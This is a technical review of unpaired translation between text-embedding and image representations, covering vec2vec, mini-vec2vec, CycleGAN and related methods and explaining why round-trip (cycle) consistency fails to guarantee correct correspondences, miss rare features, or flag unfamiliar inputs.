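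Across the twenty directions between five text models, vec2vec's translations had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct vectors and a top-1 accuracy of 0.82 to 1.00. Six of these directions connect models built on the same base network, BERT, and untranslated vectors already had a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00 in those. The other fourteen are a better test of the method because untranslated vectors scored 0.00 in all of them, while vec2vec scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

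Translation to and from CLIP was much less accurate. From Granite to CLIP, the correct vector came first for 35% of texts, with a mean rank of 227. From GTE to CLIP, it came first for 0%, with a mean rank of 3,233, not far from the 4,096 expected from guessing. In a search of 5,000 photographs by caption, the Granite translator placed the right photograph among the first 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP encoded the captions itself.

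The amount of data also mattered. With 10,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, top-1 accuracy for translation from GTE to GTR was only 0.01, but it reached 0.81 with 50,000.

### Was the cycle loss necessary?

To find out which parts vec2vec needs, Jha and colleagues removed them from the GTE-to-GTR translator and trained it again.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
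|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| No cycle loss | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| No geometry loss | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| No cycle or geometry loss | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| No tuning of settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

The system failed completely without the cycle loss, but the cycle loss was not enough on its own. The system also failed completely when it kept the cycle loss but lacked another component, including when it had every loss and lacked only the tuning. The failed versions still reached a cosine similarity of about 0.5 while ranking the correct text no better than chance, which suggests that their outputs were in the general region of GTR's embeddings but did not match individual texts.

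The evidence that the cycle loss was needed is weaker than it looks in the table, because the full system also fails often. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues trained it from fifteen random starting points on a pair of models with different base networks, and only three runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy within ten passes through the data. For two models with the same base, fourteen did. They count 25 fully trained models in total, which allows for about one full run of each reduced version. If a run succeeds one time in five, the probability that five runs all fail is $0.8^5$, or about a third, even if the missing parts made no difference. The real success rate may have been higher, since full runs could train for longer. Still, measuring how much the cycle loss contributed would take several runs of each version.

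### Translators without a cycle loss

According to *Where the Cost Falls* (2026), CycleGAN, DiscoGAN and DualGAN independently introduced the cycle loss for translating unpaired images, and a later system, CUT, replaced it with an objective that contrasts matching and non-matching examples.

For text embeddings, Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, dropped both the cycle loss and the discriminators. The method assumes that the translator is close to an orthogonal matrix and looks for reliable landmarks to fit it on. After subtracting each model's mean vector and scaling every vector to length 1, it groups each collection into 20 clusters. It then matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. If $S^A_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the centres of clusters $i$ and $j$ in A, and $S^B$ holds the same for B, the method looks for the matching $\pi$ that maximises

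$$\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} .$$

Suppose A has clusters for dogs, wolves and cats, with similarities of 0.9 between dogs and wolves, 0.3 between dogs and cats, and 0.1 between wolves and cats. B has the same three similarities, but nobody knows which cluster is which. Counting each pair once, the correct matching scores $0.9^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.91$. Swapping dogs and wolves scores $0.81 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.87$. The margin is small, and real similarities are noisy, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results.

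Each vector from A now has a list of similarities to the landmarks, which can be compared with the lists for B's vectors. The method pairs each of A's vectors with the average of the 50 vectors from B whose lists are most similar to its own, and fits an orthogonal matrix to these artificial pairs. It then refines the matrix by repeatedly translating a sample of A's vectors, finding their nearest neighbours among B's real vectors, and fitting again. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes similar refinements in earlier methods for translating single words between languages.

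Dar tested the same five text models as Jha and colleagues. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all twenty directions, and mean rank never exceeded 1.10. From E5 to GTR, top-1 accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for vec2vec. The experiment used 60,000 texts in total, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

So unpaired translation between these models doesn't require the cycle loss. Restricting the translator to near-orthogonal matrices serves the same purpose, because an orthogonal matrix $W$ can't merge two vectors and its transpose $W^\top$ undoes it exactly. For the same reason, round-trip error can't be used to tell whether such a translator is correct, since it is zero for every orthogonal matrix, even a random one.

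Cosine similarity again predicted retrieval poorly. Dar's final similarities were 0.49 to 0.71, lower than vec2vec's, but his retrieval was mostly as good or better. He attributes the difference partly to subtracting the mean vector, which accounts for about 30–70% of a typical embedding's length.

A single rotation may not suffice when the collections cover different material. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared distances between the same documents in different embedding models. Short distances agreed well, with a correlation above 0.8 on one benchmark, while the correlation for long distances fell to nearly zero. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how the models learn, that for two nearby inputs $s$ and $t$

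$$\lVert a(s) - a(t)\rVert \approx \kappa\, \lVert b(s) - b(t)\rVert ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the models. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the distance between the inputs.

The method looks for vectors in two partly overlapping databases that represent the same document. It needs 15 to 30 anchor pairs to start, which makes its task easier than vec2vec's. It describes each vector by its distances to a set of anchors, giving nearer anchors more weight, and looks for vectors with matching descriptions. It repeats this with many sets of anchors, counts how often each match recurs, and turns the most frequent matches into new anchors.

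The method includes a yes-or-no round-trip check, although it has no trained return translator or cycle loss. It considers a match between $u$ and $v$ only if each is the other's closest candidate. With 15 anchor pairs and a 30% overlap, it recovered 80–96% of the true matches on five benchmarks, and 77–83% of the matches it reported were correct. An orthogonal matrix fitted to the same 15 pairs recovered at most 12%, though 15 pairs are very few for fitting a matrix of that size.

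One ablation by Chen and colleagues shows how much the round trip contributes by itself. In a harder test with 15% overlap, 62% of the full method's matches were correct. When they used a single set of anchors instead of a vote among many, this fell to 24%, even though every match had passed the check in both directions.

### Testing what training has already optimised

When only three of fifteen runs succeed, someone has to choose which run to keep. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several, and in their stability test they judged success by top-1 accuracy, which requires matched pairs. The run with the lowest round-trip error can be chosen without pairs, but training reduces that error in every run, so a low value may show only that training achieved its objective. Dar had a milder version of this problem. For GTR and GTE, his method often settled on a worse solution until he raised the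 number of clusters from 20 to 30, and without pairs it would be harder to tell that a change was needed.

A minimum precaution is to measure round-trip error on vectors that neither translator saw in training, since a large network may have memorised the ones it did see. This isn't sufficient, because $g$ has learned to reverse whatever $f$ produces and can do so on new inputs too. Zhu and colleagues observed that test images were often nearly unchanged after a round trip, even when aerial photographs were translated into street maps, which should contain much less detail, and back.

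Replacing $g$ with a separately fitted return map also helps. The refitting test from the dog and wolf example does this to measure how much information $f$ has kept. The test can't reveal a wrong correspondence, though, because a map fitted to the outputs of the backwards quarter turn will undo the turn.

For that, the return map should come from a source that never used $f$'s outputs, such as a second training run with a different random start. Suppose one run learned the backwards turn and the other learned the correct return, $(y_1, y_2) \mapsto (y_2, -y_1)$. The vector $(3, 1)$ then goes to $(1, -3)$ and comes back as $(-3, -1)$, a squared error of 40 instead of zero. A large error shows that at least one of the runs is wrong. A small error is encouraging but not conclusive, because both runs could have learned the same mistake.

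Even a few matched pairs are more informative. A translator at chance level ranks the right text first among 8,192 candidates once in 8,192 attempts, so the probability that it succeeds at least once in 30 attempts is about 0.4%. A translator with 80% accuracy should succeed about 24 times. Thirty matched texts are therefore enough to tell a successful run from a failed one, at least for texts of the same kind. Several vec2vec translators that had done well on Natural Questions rarely ranked the right text first on medical records.

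## Testing rare and shifted inputs

A translator can completely lose a distinction that few inputs involve and still score almost perfectly on average. Suppose A's vectors have three entries. The first two hold common features with variances of 10 and 1. The third is 1 for texts that report a penicillin allergy, about one text in 10,000, and 0 for all others. An entry that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, here about 0.0001, so the total variance is about 11.

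Suppose the round trip returns the first two entries exactly and always returns 0 for the third. The squared error is 1 on texts that report the allergy and 0 on all others, so it averages 0.0001. The fraction of variance explained is $1 - 0.0001/11$, or 0.99999, even though the translators have erased every report of the allergy.

Training on average error does little to prevent this. Removing an error equal to 1% of the first feature's variance lowers the loss by 0.1, a thousand times as much as restoring the allergy entry. If a translation could carry only two numbers, dropping the allergy would minimize squared error. The average also depends on the mix of inputs. At a clinic where one text in ten reports the allergy, the same translators would have a mean squared error of 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

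### Groups, tails and minimal pairs

One remedy is to report the error separately for each group of inputs. This requires labels for A's inputs but doesn't require any of B's vectors. Suppose ordinary imprecision in the translators adds 0.11 to the mean squared error of every group. Texts without the allergy then have an average error of 0.11, and texts with it have an average error of 1.11, about ten times as much. But the fraction of variance explained within the allergy group is still about 0.9, because the two common features vary as much there as elsewhere. It is therefore better to compare a group's error with the errors of other groups than with its own variance.

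Without labels, one can look at the largest errors. The 99.9th percentile is not extreme enough for a feature found in one text in 10,000, because all the affected texts can lie above it. Ordinary texts may also have large errors. If the imprecision of 0.11 falls on a single entry and follows a bell curve, about 260 of 100,000 ordinary texts will have a squared error above 1, compared with ten allergy texts. Someone would have to read the few hundred texts with the largest errors and notice what ten of them have in common. Grouping the errors by direction can help, since a lost feature leaves nearly the same difference between $x$ and $g(f(x))$ every time.

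The most direct test uses *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ only in the distinction of interest, such as "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin". *ALEE* (2026) uses minimal pairs to evaluate text embeddings in different languages. For a round trip, let $d = a(s) - a(s')$ be the difference between the two vectors before the trip, and let $d' = g(f(a(s))) - g(f(a(s')))$ be the difference afterwards. The share of the separation that survives is

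$$\rho = \frac{d' \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2} .$$

A value of 1 means the round trip preserved the difference, 0 means it removed the difference, and a negative value means it reversed the difference. In the example, $d = (0, 0, 1)$ and $d' = (0, 0, 0)$, so $\rho = 0$ even though the fraction of variance explained is 0.99999. The dot product ignores any new difference at right angles to the original one, so a pair can't pass just because its two vectors came back different in an unrelated direction.

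Minimal pairs work well because the common features are the same in both inputs and cancel out. But they only test distinctions that someone has thought of, and they can't test the translators if A already gives both inputs the same vector.

### Finding enough cases

A random sample of 100,000 texts contains about ten that report the allergy, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Ten cases are too few to rule out a high failure rate, because translators that failed on 26% of allergy texts would still succeed on all ten 5% of the time. With 300 cases, translators that failed on only 1% would have the same 5% chance of succeeding on all of them, but collecting 300 cases at random would take about three million texts.

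Testers therefore have to seek out rare cases. They can select them from an archive by keyword or label, or make minimal pairs by editing ordinary texts. Edited texts may differ from natural ones in other ways, so testing both kinds is worthwhile.

An adversarial search can find lost distinctions that nobody has labelled by looking for two real inputs that are far apart in A but have nearly the same translation. In the allergy example, an allergy text has almost the same translation as some ordinary text with similar common features, although the two are at least 1 apart in A. Checking only the nearest neighbours of each translation keeps the computation manageable. When representations have hundreds of entries instead of three, close neighbours may be scarce, and it may be necessary to edit inputs step by step to make their translations coincide.

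### vec2vec on medical records

vec2vec's results outside its training domain show how an average can hide a failure on real data. Jha and colleagues also tested their translators on 8,192 patient records from a hospital database called MIMIC, a pool as large as those they used for Natural Questions.

| Translation | Cosine, Natural Questions | Cosine, medical | Top-1, Natural Questions | Top-1, medical | Mean rank, medical |
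|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 23 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 346 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1,414 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,030 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 18 |

Across the fourteen directions between models with different base networks, cosine similarity fell by only 0.01 to 0.08, but top-1 accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 0.60. Translation worked much better on tweets. The worst direction, GTR to E5, still had a top-1 accuracy of 0.53, but the pool contained only 800 tweets, which makes it easier for the correct match to rank first.

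Part of the decline may occur because patient records probably resemble each other more than encyclopedia passages do. From Granite to GTE, the rival matching method again had a high cosine similarity (0.92) but a top-1 accuracy of 0.00. Its outputs are weighted averages of the candidate vectors, so a blend of many records can evidently lie very close to each of them. The records can still be told apart, since comparing GTE's vectors directly with E5's, without translation, identified the right record 98% of the time. Translating in that direction with vec2vec reduced this to 54%.

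Jha and colleagues instead describe the translator as "robust to (sometimes very) out-of-distribution inputs" and conclude that it has learned relations that hold across domains. Their evidence includes a test that compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions. After translation from Granite to GTE, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation. When the same model encoded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was 76% for Granite and 100% for GTE. For translation from GTR to E5, it was 9%, the same as without translation.

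Both readings have some support. A mean rank of 346 among 8,192 puts the correct record in roughly the top 4%, so the translation must preserve much of the record's general content, but it loses most of the finer differences between patients. *Where the Cost Falls* describes a similar pattern in image translation, where cycle consistency preserves coarse structure but lets finer detail change. An attacker who wants to know roughly what a leaked record is about may find the translation good enough, but a hospital that needs to retrieve a particular patient's record would not.

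All these figures measure correspondence in one direction. The vec2vec paper does not report the round-trip error on the medical records, even in its appendices, so it is unknown whether that error rose along with the failures or stayed as steady as the cosine similarity.

### Round-trip error as an alarm

If unfamiliar inputs usually come back damaged, a large round-trip error could warn users not to trust a translation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Cycle Consistency-based Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks in Inverse Imaging Problems*, using networks that sharpen blurred photographs or enlarge small ones. These networks learn only one direction. The return from a sharp photograph to a blurred one is a fixed calculation because the blur is known.

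One study sent each image around the cycle three to five times and fitted a curve to the changes between successive results. A small classifier used five numbers from this process to decide whether the original input was normal. For the sharpening network, the classifier was trained on clean images and images with Gaussian noise, then tested on equal numbers of normal and corrupted images.

| Classifier's input | Correct on Gaussian noise | Correct on salt-and-pepper noise |
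|---|---|---|
| Error of one round trip | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Five numbers from repeated trips | 85.0% | 98.0% |

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not occur in the classifier's training data. Guessing would be right half the time, and by that standard the ordinary round-trip error was a poor alarm on its own. Part of the problem was that the threshold had been chosen on Gaussian noise and was wrong for salt-and-pepper noise. The single-trip classifier's reported ranking score for salt-and-pepper noise was perfect, so corrupted images consistently scored higher than normal ones.

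Huang and colleagues tested the enlarging networks on unfamiliar subjects, using separate networks for anime, microscope images and faces, and 100 test images of each kind. The alarm for the anime network caught 97.1% of microscope images and 89.1% of faces. The researchers report accuracies of 74.3% and 80.9% on unfamiliar images for the microscopy and face networks, respectively. On familiar images the alarm was right more than 85% of the time, so up to 15% of them could have set off false alarms. These rates are good enough to detect when a whole collection has changed, but not to find a rare input. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the false-alarm rate is 10%, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

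Huang and colleagues also derive bounds that relate the change on a further trip to the error of the translation. In the notation used here, let $G(y) = f(g(y))$ be a round trip from B, and let $y_0 = f(a(s))$ be the translation under test. Assume that $G$ returns the correct vector $b(s)$ unchanged, and that it never stretches the distance between two nearby vectors by more than a factor $L$. Then

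$$(1 - L)\,\lVert y_0 - b(s)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert G(y_0) - y_0\rVert \;\le\; (1 + L)\,\lVert y_0 - b(s)\rVert .$$

The right-hand inequality makes a large change reliable evidence of a bad translation. The left-hand one makes a small change evidence of a good translation, but only if $L$ is below 1, so that each round trip shrinks errors. Training on the cycle loss makes this less likely because it pushes $G$ towards leaving every vector unchanged, which gives an $L$ of about 1 and a lower bound of zero. The backwards quarter turn is the extreme case. Even the assumption that $b(s)$ comes back unchanged may fail on an unfamiliar input, and then the check can flag a correct translation as bad.

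Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss realistic details invented by advanced networks, and that it requires a known return process. Some of the same researchers removed that requirement in a later study, *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They worked with a network that turns microscope images of unstained tissue into images that look chemically stained. They trained a second network for the return, ran five cycles, and gave the resulting series of images to a classifier called AQuA. AQuA classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images correctly and caught 99.8% of the bad ones. On about 2,400 lung images, the figures were 97.8% and 99.5%. If good and bad images were equally common in the lung test, AQuA wrongly flagged about 4% of the good ones.

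The bad images in these tests came from translators whose training had stopped too early, and the good images came from fully trained ones. The scores therefore measure how well AQuA recognises a bad translator rather than an input that a good translator handles badly. For example, one lung image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in the training data. AQuA accepted the stained version, but the pathologists rejected it. The scoring counted AQuA's decision as correct because a fully trained translator had produced the image.

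Inputs far from the training data can also return almost perfectly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove this for linear autoencoders in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. A round trip through a linear autoencoder keeps the part of a vector that lies along certain directions and discards the rest. If all the training data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the autoencoder learns to keep that direction, so the vector (1000, 1000) returns exactly even though it is far from the data. Networks built from ReLU units can behave similarly, because far enough from the data no more units switch on or off and the network acts like a linear map.

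They found the same problem in an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. When they decoded a point away from the normal data in its two-number middle layer, the resulting image resembled none of the three digits. The image's round-trip error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits. Whether the problem appeared depended on the random seed and the choice of digits.

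Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such inputs before relying on the alarm. A middle layer of two numbers is small enough to check point by point. For larger layers, they suggest repeatedly adjusting an artificial input to lower its error. With translators, it would also be sensible to measure how far each new vector lies from the training vectors, which would flag (1000, 1000). This distance should be measured in A's own space, since Bouman and Heskes found that anomalies can lie close to normal data in the middle layer.

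### Features that appear or vanish to match frequencies

Distribution matching can cause failures when a feature is common in one training collection and rare in the other. Suppose half the scans in A's collection show tumours and none in B's do. A correct $f$ would produce tumours half the time, and the discriminator would learn to classify any image with a tumour as a translation. The translator $f$ would then have to remove the tumours for its outputs to pass as real scans from B. More generally, if a share $p$ of the source collection and a share $q$ of the target collection have a feature, the outputs can match the target only if the translator adds or removes the feature in at least a share $|p - q|$ of cases.

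Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed this with two types of brain MRI scan, Flair and T1. They trained eleven CycleGANs to translate Flair into T1. Half of the Flair training scans always had tumours, while the share of T1 training scans with tumours varied from 0% to 100%. They then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which had tumours, and used a separate classifier to look for tumours in the results. The classifier found more tumours when more of the T1 training scans had them. The model trained on T1 scans without tumours tended to remove them, and the model trained only on T1 scans with tumours added them to healthy brains. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the trend across the eleven models is stronger evidence than any single diagnosis.

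Removing a tumour completely should increase the cycle loss, because $g$ would have no information about which brains had tumours. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the translation can carry traces of the original, so a good round trip doesn't rule out a removed tumour. Comparing the overall share of tumours in the translations with the share in the target collection doesn't help either, because the two match precisely when the translator has made this mistake. Detecting it requires comparing each scan's diagnosis before and after translation. If experts have marked the tumours, the review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) suggests correcting this by adding a reconstruction loss for the marked areas.

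The vec2vec experiments largely avoided this problem because both training collections were random samples from Natural Questions. An attacker who had only a leaked database of embedded patient records would have to train on those embeddings and on whatever texts were available for the other model. Diseases would then appear far more often in the patient records than in the other texts, and distribution matching would favor translations that hide the diseases.

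### Lost, or only badly extrapolated

Cohen and colleagues also trained networks on matched scans with only a pixel-by-pixel loss, so no discriminator rewarded them for removing tumours. These networks translated tumours well except when the training data contained none. In that case they had to extrapolate, because they had no examples of how a tumour should look in the other type of scan. The same problem may explain part of CycleGAN's failure at 0%, but not why its results kept changing at tumour shares where the pixel-trained networks' results were steady. CycleGAN also lacked matched scans, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the discriminator's effect. However, networks with both matched scans and a discriminator showed some of the same bias, with tumours growing in their translations as the share of tumours in training rose.

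A round trip can fail because a translator extrapolates badly or because B doesn't encode the information. More training data can fix only the first problem. For example, suppose $f$ leaves numbers unchanged, while $g$ was trained only on numbers between −1 and 1 and levels off outside that range. The round trip then returns both 2 and 3 as 1, even though $f$ kept them distinct.

A minimal pair that comes back merged can be traced in two steps:

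| Translations of the pair | Further check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different | A refitted return map separates the pair | $g$ extrapolated badly |
| The same | B's own vectors for the pair differ | $f$ dropped something that B can represent |
| The same | B's own vectors for the pair are also the same | B doesn't make the distinction |

The data for refitting need to include many rare or shifted inputs, or the new map may extrapolate as badly as $g$. Ten examples are too few for a flexible map, though a linear map fitted to them may still detect a single yes-or-no feature. In the second case, training $f$ on more such inputs may help, as adding tumours to the training data did for the pixel-trained networks.

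Refitting could also help show whether vec2vec's translators merged the vectors of different patients' medical records or kept them distinct but sent them to the wrong places in B's space. The published retrieval scores fit either explanation.

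## Wrong correspondences that return perfectly

A translator can keep all of A's vectors distinct, produce outputs that look exactly like B's own vectors, and still send every input to the wrong place. Unpaired training relies on an argument that seems to rule this out:

1. The translations, taken together, have the same distribution as B's own vectors.
2. Every round trip returns its starting vector, whether it starts in A or in B.
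3. Therefore $f(a(s)) = b(s)$ for every input $s$.

The first premise excludes a translator that gives every input the same output. The second excludes one that maps different inputs to the same output, and this was the original argument for the cycle loss. But neither premise depends on $a(s)$ and $b(s)$ coming from the same input $s$. The conclusion also requires that only one pair of translators satisfies both premises, which is usually false.

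To see why, take a correct pair $f$ and $g$ that satisfies both premises. Let $m$ be a *measure-preserving automorphism* of A's representations, an invertible rearrangement of the space that moves some vectors but leaves the probability distribution unchanged. Apply $m$ before $f$, and undo it after $g$:

$$f'(x) = f(m(x)), \qquad g'(y) = m^{-1}(g(y)).$$

Because $m(x)$ has the same distribution as $x$, the outputs of $f'$ have the same distribution as those of $f$. Round trips also succeed, since

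$$g'(f'(x)) = m^{-1}\big(g(f(m(x)))\big) = m^{-1}(m(x)) = x,$$

and the same cancellation works from B. Yet $f'(a(s)) = f(m(a(s)))$, which is the translation of a different vector whenever $m$ moves $a(s)$. A discriminator could catch the backwards quarter turn if B's cloud of vectors was lopsided. It can't catch $f'$, however good it is.

### A swap and a reflection

Suppose each network has one vector for dogs and one for cats, and half the animals are dogs. If $m$ swaps A's two vectors, $f'$ translates dog to cat and cat to dog, and $g'$ swaps them back. Half of the translated vectors are still dog vectors and the round-trip error is zero, but every translation is wrong. If the two vectors stood for seeking and avoiding something, the same swap would reverse a transferred goal.

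If 60% of the animals are dogs, the swap no longer preserves the distribution. Only 40% of the translations would be dogs, compared with 60% of B's own vectors, and about 50 vectors from each side would show a difference of two standard errors. At 51% dogs, it would take about 5,000 from each side. This comparison also assumes that both collections have the same mix of animals. If A's collection is 60% dogs and B's is 40% dogs, the swap matches the distributions exactly and the correct translation doesn't.

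The number of wrong translators grows quickly with the number of equally common states. With ten such states, $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ one-to-one translators pass both tests, and only one is correct.

Continuous features have the same problem. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bell curve with mean $\mu$, which the reflection $m(x) = 2\mu - x$ leaves unchanged. Suppose both networks store the brightness of a photograph as the same number, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the translator applies this reflection, a bright photograph's value of 7 becomes 3, which B's later layers would treat as dark. The return translator reflects 3 back to 7. The fraction of variance explained is 1 for the round trip. For the correspondence it is $1 - 4 = -3$, lower than the 0 that always answering 5 would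 score, because each translation is off by twice the photograph's distance from the mean.

A lopsided distribution doesn't prevent this if the translator is flexible. Let $F(x)$ be the share of values below $x$. For any continuous distribution on an interval, the map $m(x) = F^{-1}(1 - F(x))$ swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on, and preserves the distribution. Lopsidedness helps only when something stops the translator from stretching the space, as vec2vec's geometry loss and mini-vec2vec's orthogonal matrix do.

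With two or more dimensions, there are infinitely many wrong answers. De Bézenac and colleagues prove this by reshaping each network's distribution into the same round Gaussian. Rotating the Gaussian doesn't change it, so a translator can reshape one network's distribution into the Gaussian, rotate it by any angle, and then reshape it into the other network's distribution. Each angle gives another pair of translators that passes both tests. In images, they explain, such a mistake could turn photographs of beaches into paintings of mountains and photographs of mountains into paintings of beaches.

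### The set of exact solutions

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, worked out how all the exact solutions are related. An exact solution is a pair of translators that matches both distributions perfectly and has zero cycle loss. They first prove the result above, that any rearrangement $m$ turns one exact solution into a different one. They then prove the converse. If $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$ are both exact solutions, then $m = g \circ f'$ preserves A's distribution, and

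$$f(m(x)) = f(g(f'(x))) = f'(x).$$

So exactly one rearrangement leads from any solution to any other, and there are as many solutions as rearrangements, counting the one that leaves everything in place. Mathematicians call a set with this structure a principal homogeneous space. The structure does not single out any member, so nothing in the two losses distinguishes the correct translation from the others.

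The result applies widely, because Moriakov and colleagues show that a rearrangement exists whenever any part of the distribution is continuous, or whenever two separate vectors are equally likely. Many of these rearrangements are too jagged for a neural network to learn. But if a smooth, invertible model can generate the data from a bell-shaped cloud, then rotating the cloud rearranges the data smoothly.

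To see whether training would produce such a solution, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into the same collection. The network tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, rather than leave each one unchanged, which is the natural solution. It lacked shortcut connections from early to late layers, which would have made copying easier, and the researchers suspect that architecture strongly influences how often this happens.

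They also trained CycleGANs on two types of brain MRI scan and then flipped the outputs left to right. Brains are roughly symmetrical, so a flipped scan still looks like a scan. Flipping raised the test loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But in one direction of translation, the match with the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, or about seven times the squared error.

One possible remedy is an *identity loss*, which penalises a translator for changing its input. With this loss added, flipping raised the total loss from 0.46 to 2.31, which clearly separated the two versions, but the translations improved only to 24.6 decibels. The remedy also assumes that an unchanged vector means the same thing on both sides. This is reasonable for two images with the same pixel grid, but the twelfth entry of A's vector has no particular relation to the twelfth entry of B's.

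### Invertibility by design

If approximate round trips were the problem, exact ones should solve it. Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020), in *AlignFlow*, built a system whose round trips are always exact. It uses *normalizing flows*, networks that can run backwards because every layer is invertible. One flow $h_A$ turns vectors from a shared latent space into A's data, and another, $h_B$, turns them into B's. The translators are

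$$f = h_B \circ h_A^{-1}, \qquad g = h_A \circ h_B^{-1},$$

so $g(f(x)) = x$ for any weights, including the random ones that the system has before training. The cycle loss is always zero and therefore can't help to choose between translators.

Grover and colleagues say that this design reduces the ambiguity but does not provably eliminate it. Inserting a rotation $R$ between the flows shows why. If the latent vectors follow a round, bell-shaped distribution, then $h_B \circ R \circ h_A^{-1}$ matches B's distribution just as well and is still invertible.

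The AlignFlow image tests used matched pairs to measure correspondence after unpaired training. On street scenes, AlignFlow, which is exactly invertible, had mean squared errors of 0.26 and 0.22 in the two directions when trained with only an adversarial loss, about twice CycleGAN's 0.13 and 0.12. On building facades, its errors were slightly lower than CycleGAN's. When the flows were also trained to assign high probability to real images, AlignFlow had a lower error than CycleGAN in five of six comparisons. The systems also differ in architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of exact invertibility. They do show that perfect round trips did not guarantee a better correspondence.

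### Why image translators often get it right

CycleGAN often turns horses into zebras in the same pose, even though many other translators would satisfy its training losses. De Bézenac and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards small changes. In a toy problem with two sets of points in a plane, A and B, CycleGAN found the right pairing when B was a shifted copy of A, but not when B was also rotated. The bias depends partly on the initial weights. In another toy problem, CycleGAN found the right pairing when these weights were small, but not when they were a hundred times larger.

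They then built a test in which the smallest change is sometimes the wrong one. The first collection had images with a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right, and the second had images with a 0 on the right or a 1 on the left. A translator can change only the digit or only the position. Either choice matches the distributions and allows perfect round trips.

CycleGAN's outputs belonged to the target collection 99.9% of the time. It almost always kept the position and changed the digit, so it scored 99.9% when the task was to keep the position and 0% when the task was to keep the digit. Both tasks have the same training data, so no method that uses only the two collections can solve both.

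De Bézenac and colleagues therefore add a cost that defines what a translation should preserve, and look for the translator with the lowest total cost. They show that this translator is unique for continuous distributions and a broad family of costs. By leaving features associated with position out of the cost, they got the digit and its new position right 83% of the time. Choosing those features required a classifier trained to recognise position, so the missing information came from labels.

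A bias towards small changes helps less with network representations, because the correct translation may be a rotation that moves every vector a long way.

### Two formats for the same movements

The network that Brito and colleagues trained on recorded movements shows what a cycle loss does when nothing else connects the two sides. The two formats have separate input and output stages but share the encoder and decoder between them. The encoder turns each frame of a movement into a code of 64 numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within each format and pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. For the main comparison, Brito and colleagues trained each version from three random starting points.

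To compute the cycle loss, the network encodes a movement from one format, decodes it into the other, then encodes the result and decodes it back into the first. The loss compares the two codes with each other and the original movement with the final one. It doesn't compare the intermediate movement with anything.

In the main test, the full format used 263 numbers per frame and the rotation format 134. The table shows how often a code from the rotation format retrieved its exact counterpart among 4,384 movements. It also shows the average error in joint position when the full format's output stage decoded its own codes and when it decoded those from the rotation format.

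| Training | Direct retrieval | Error, own codes | Error, other format's codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle loss | 0.16–1.64% | 43–44 mm | 199–222 mm |
| Cycle loss | 0.09–0.16% | 33 mm | 434–510 mm |
| 64 matched movements | 88–90% | 43–44 mm | 74–80 mm |

The cycle loss improved reconstruction within the full format but more than doubled the error of translation into it. Missing information in the rotation format can't explain this, because the version without the cycle loss had the same inputs. Brito and colleagues also ran a control with two identical formats and no cycle loss. Direct retrieval accuracy was still only 6–18%, although a flexible linear comparison fitted on matched movements raised it above 99.6%. So two input stages in the same network can learn different codes even when they receive the same data.

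As the fitted rotation showed earlier, the two sets of codes from the cycle-trained network had a regular relationship. Each half of the cycle loss contributed to it. In one run, retrieval after fitting was 83% with neither half, 89% with only the comparison of codes, 84% with only the comparison of movements, and 94% with both. The relationship also helped with decoding, as a linear map fitted on 200,000 matched frames reduced the cross-format error from 497 mm to 82 mm.

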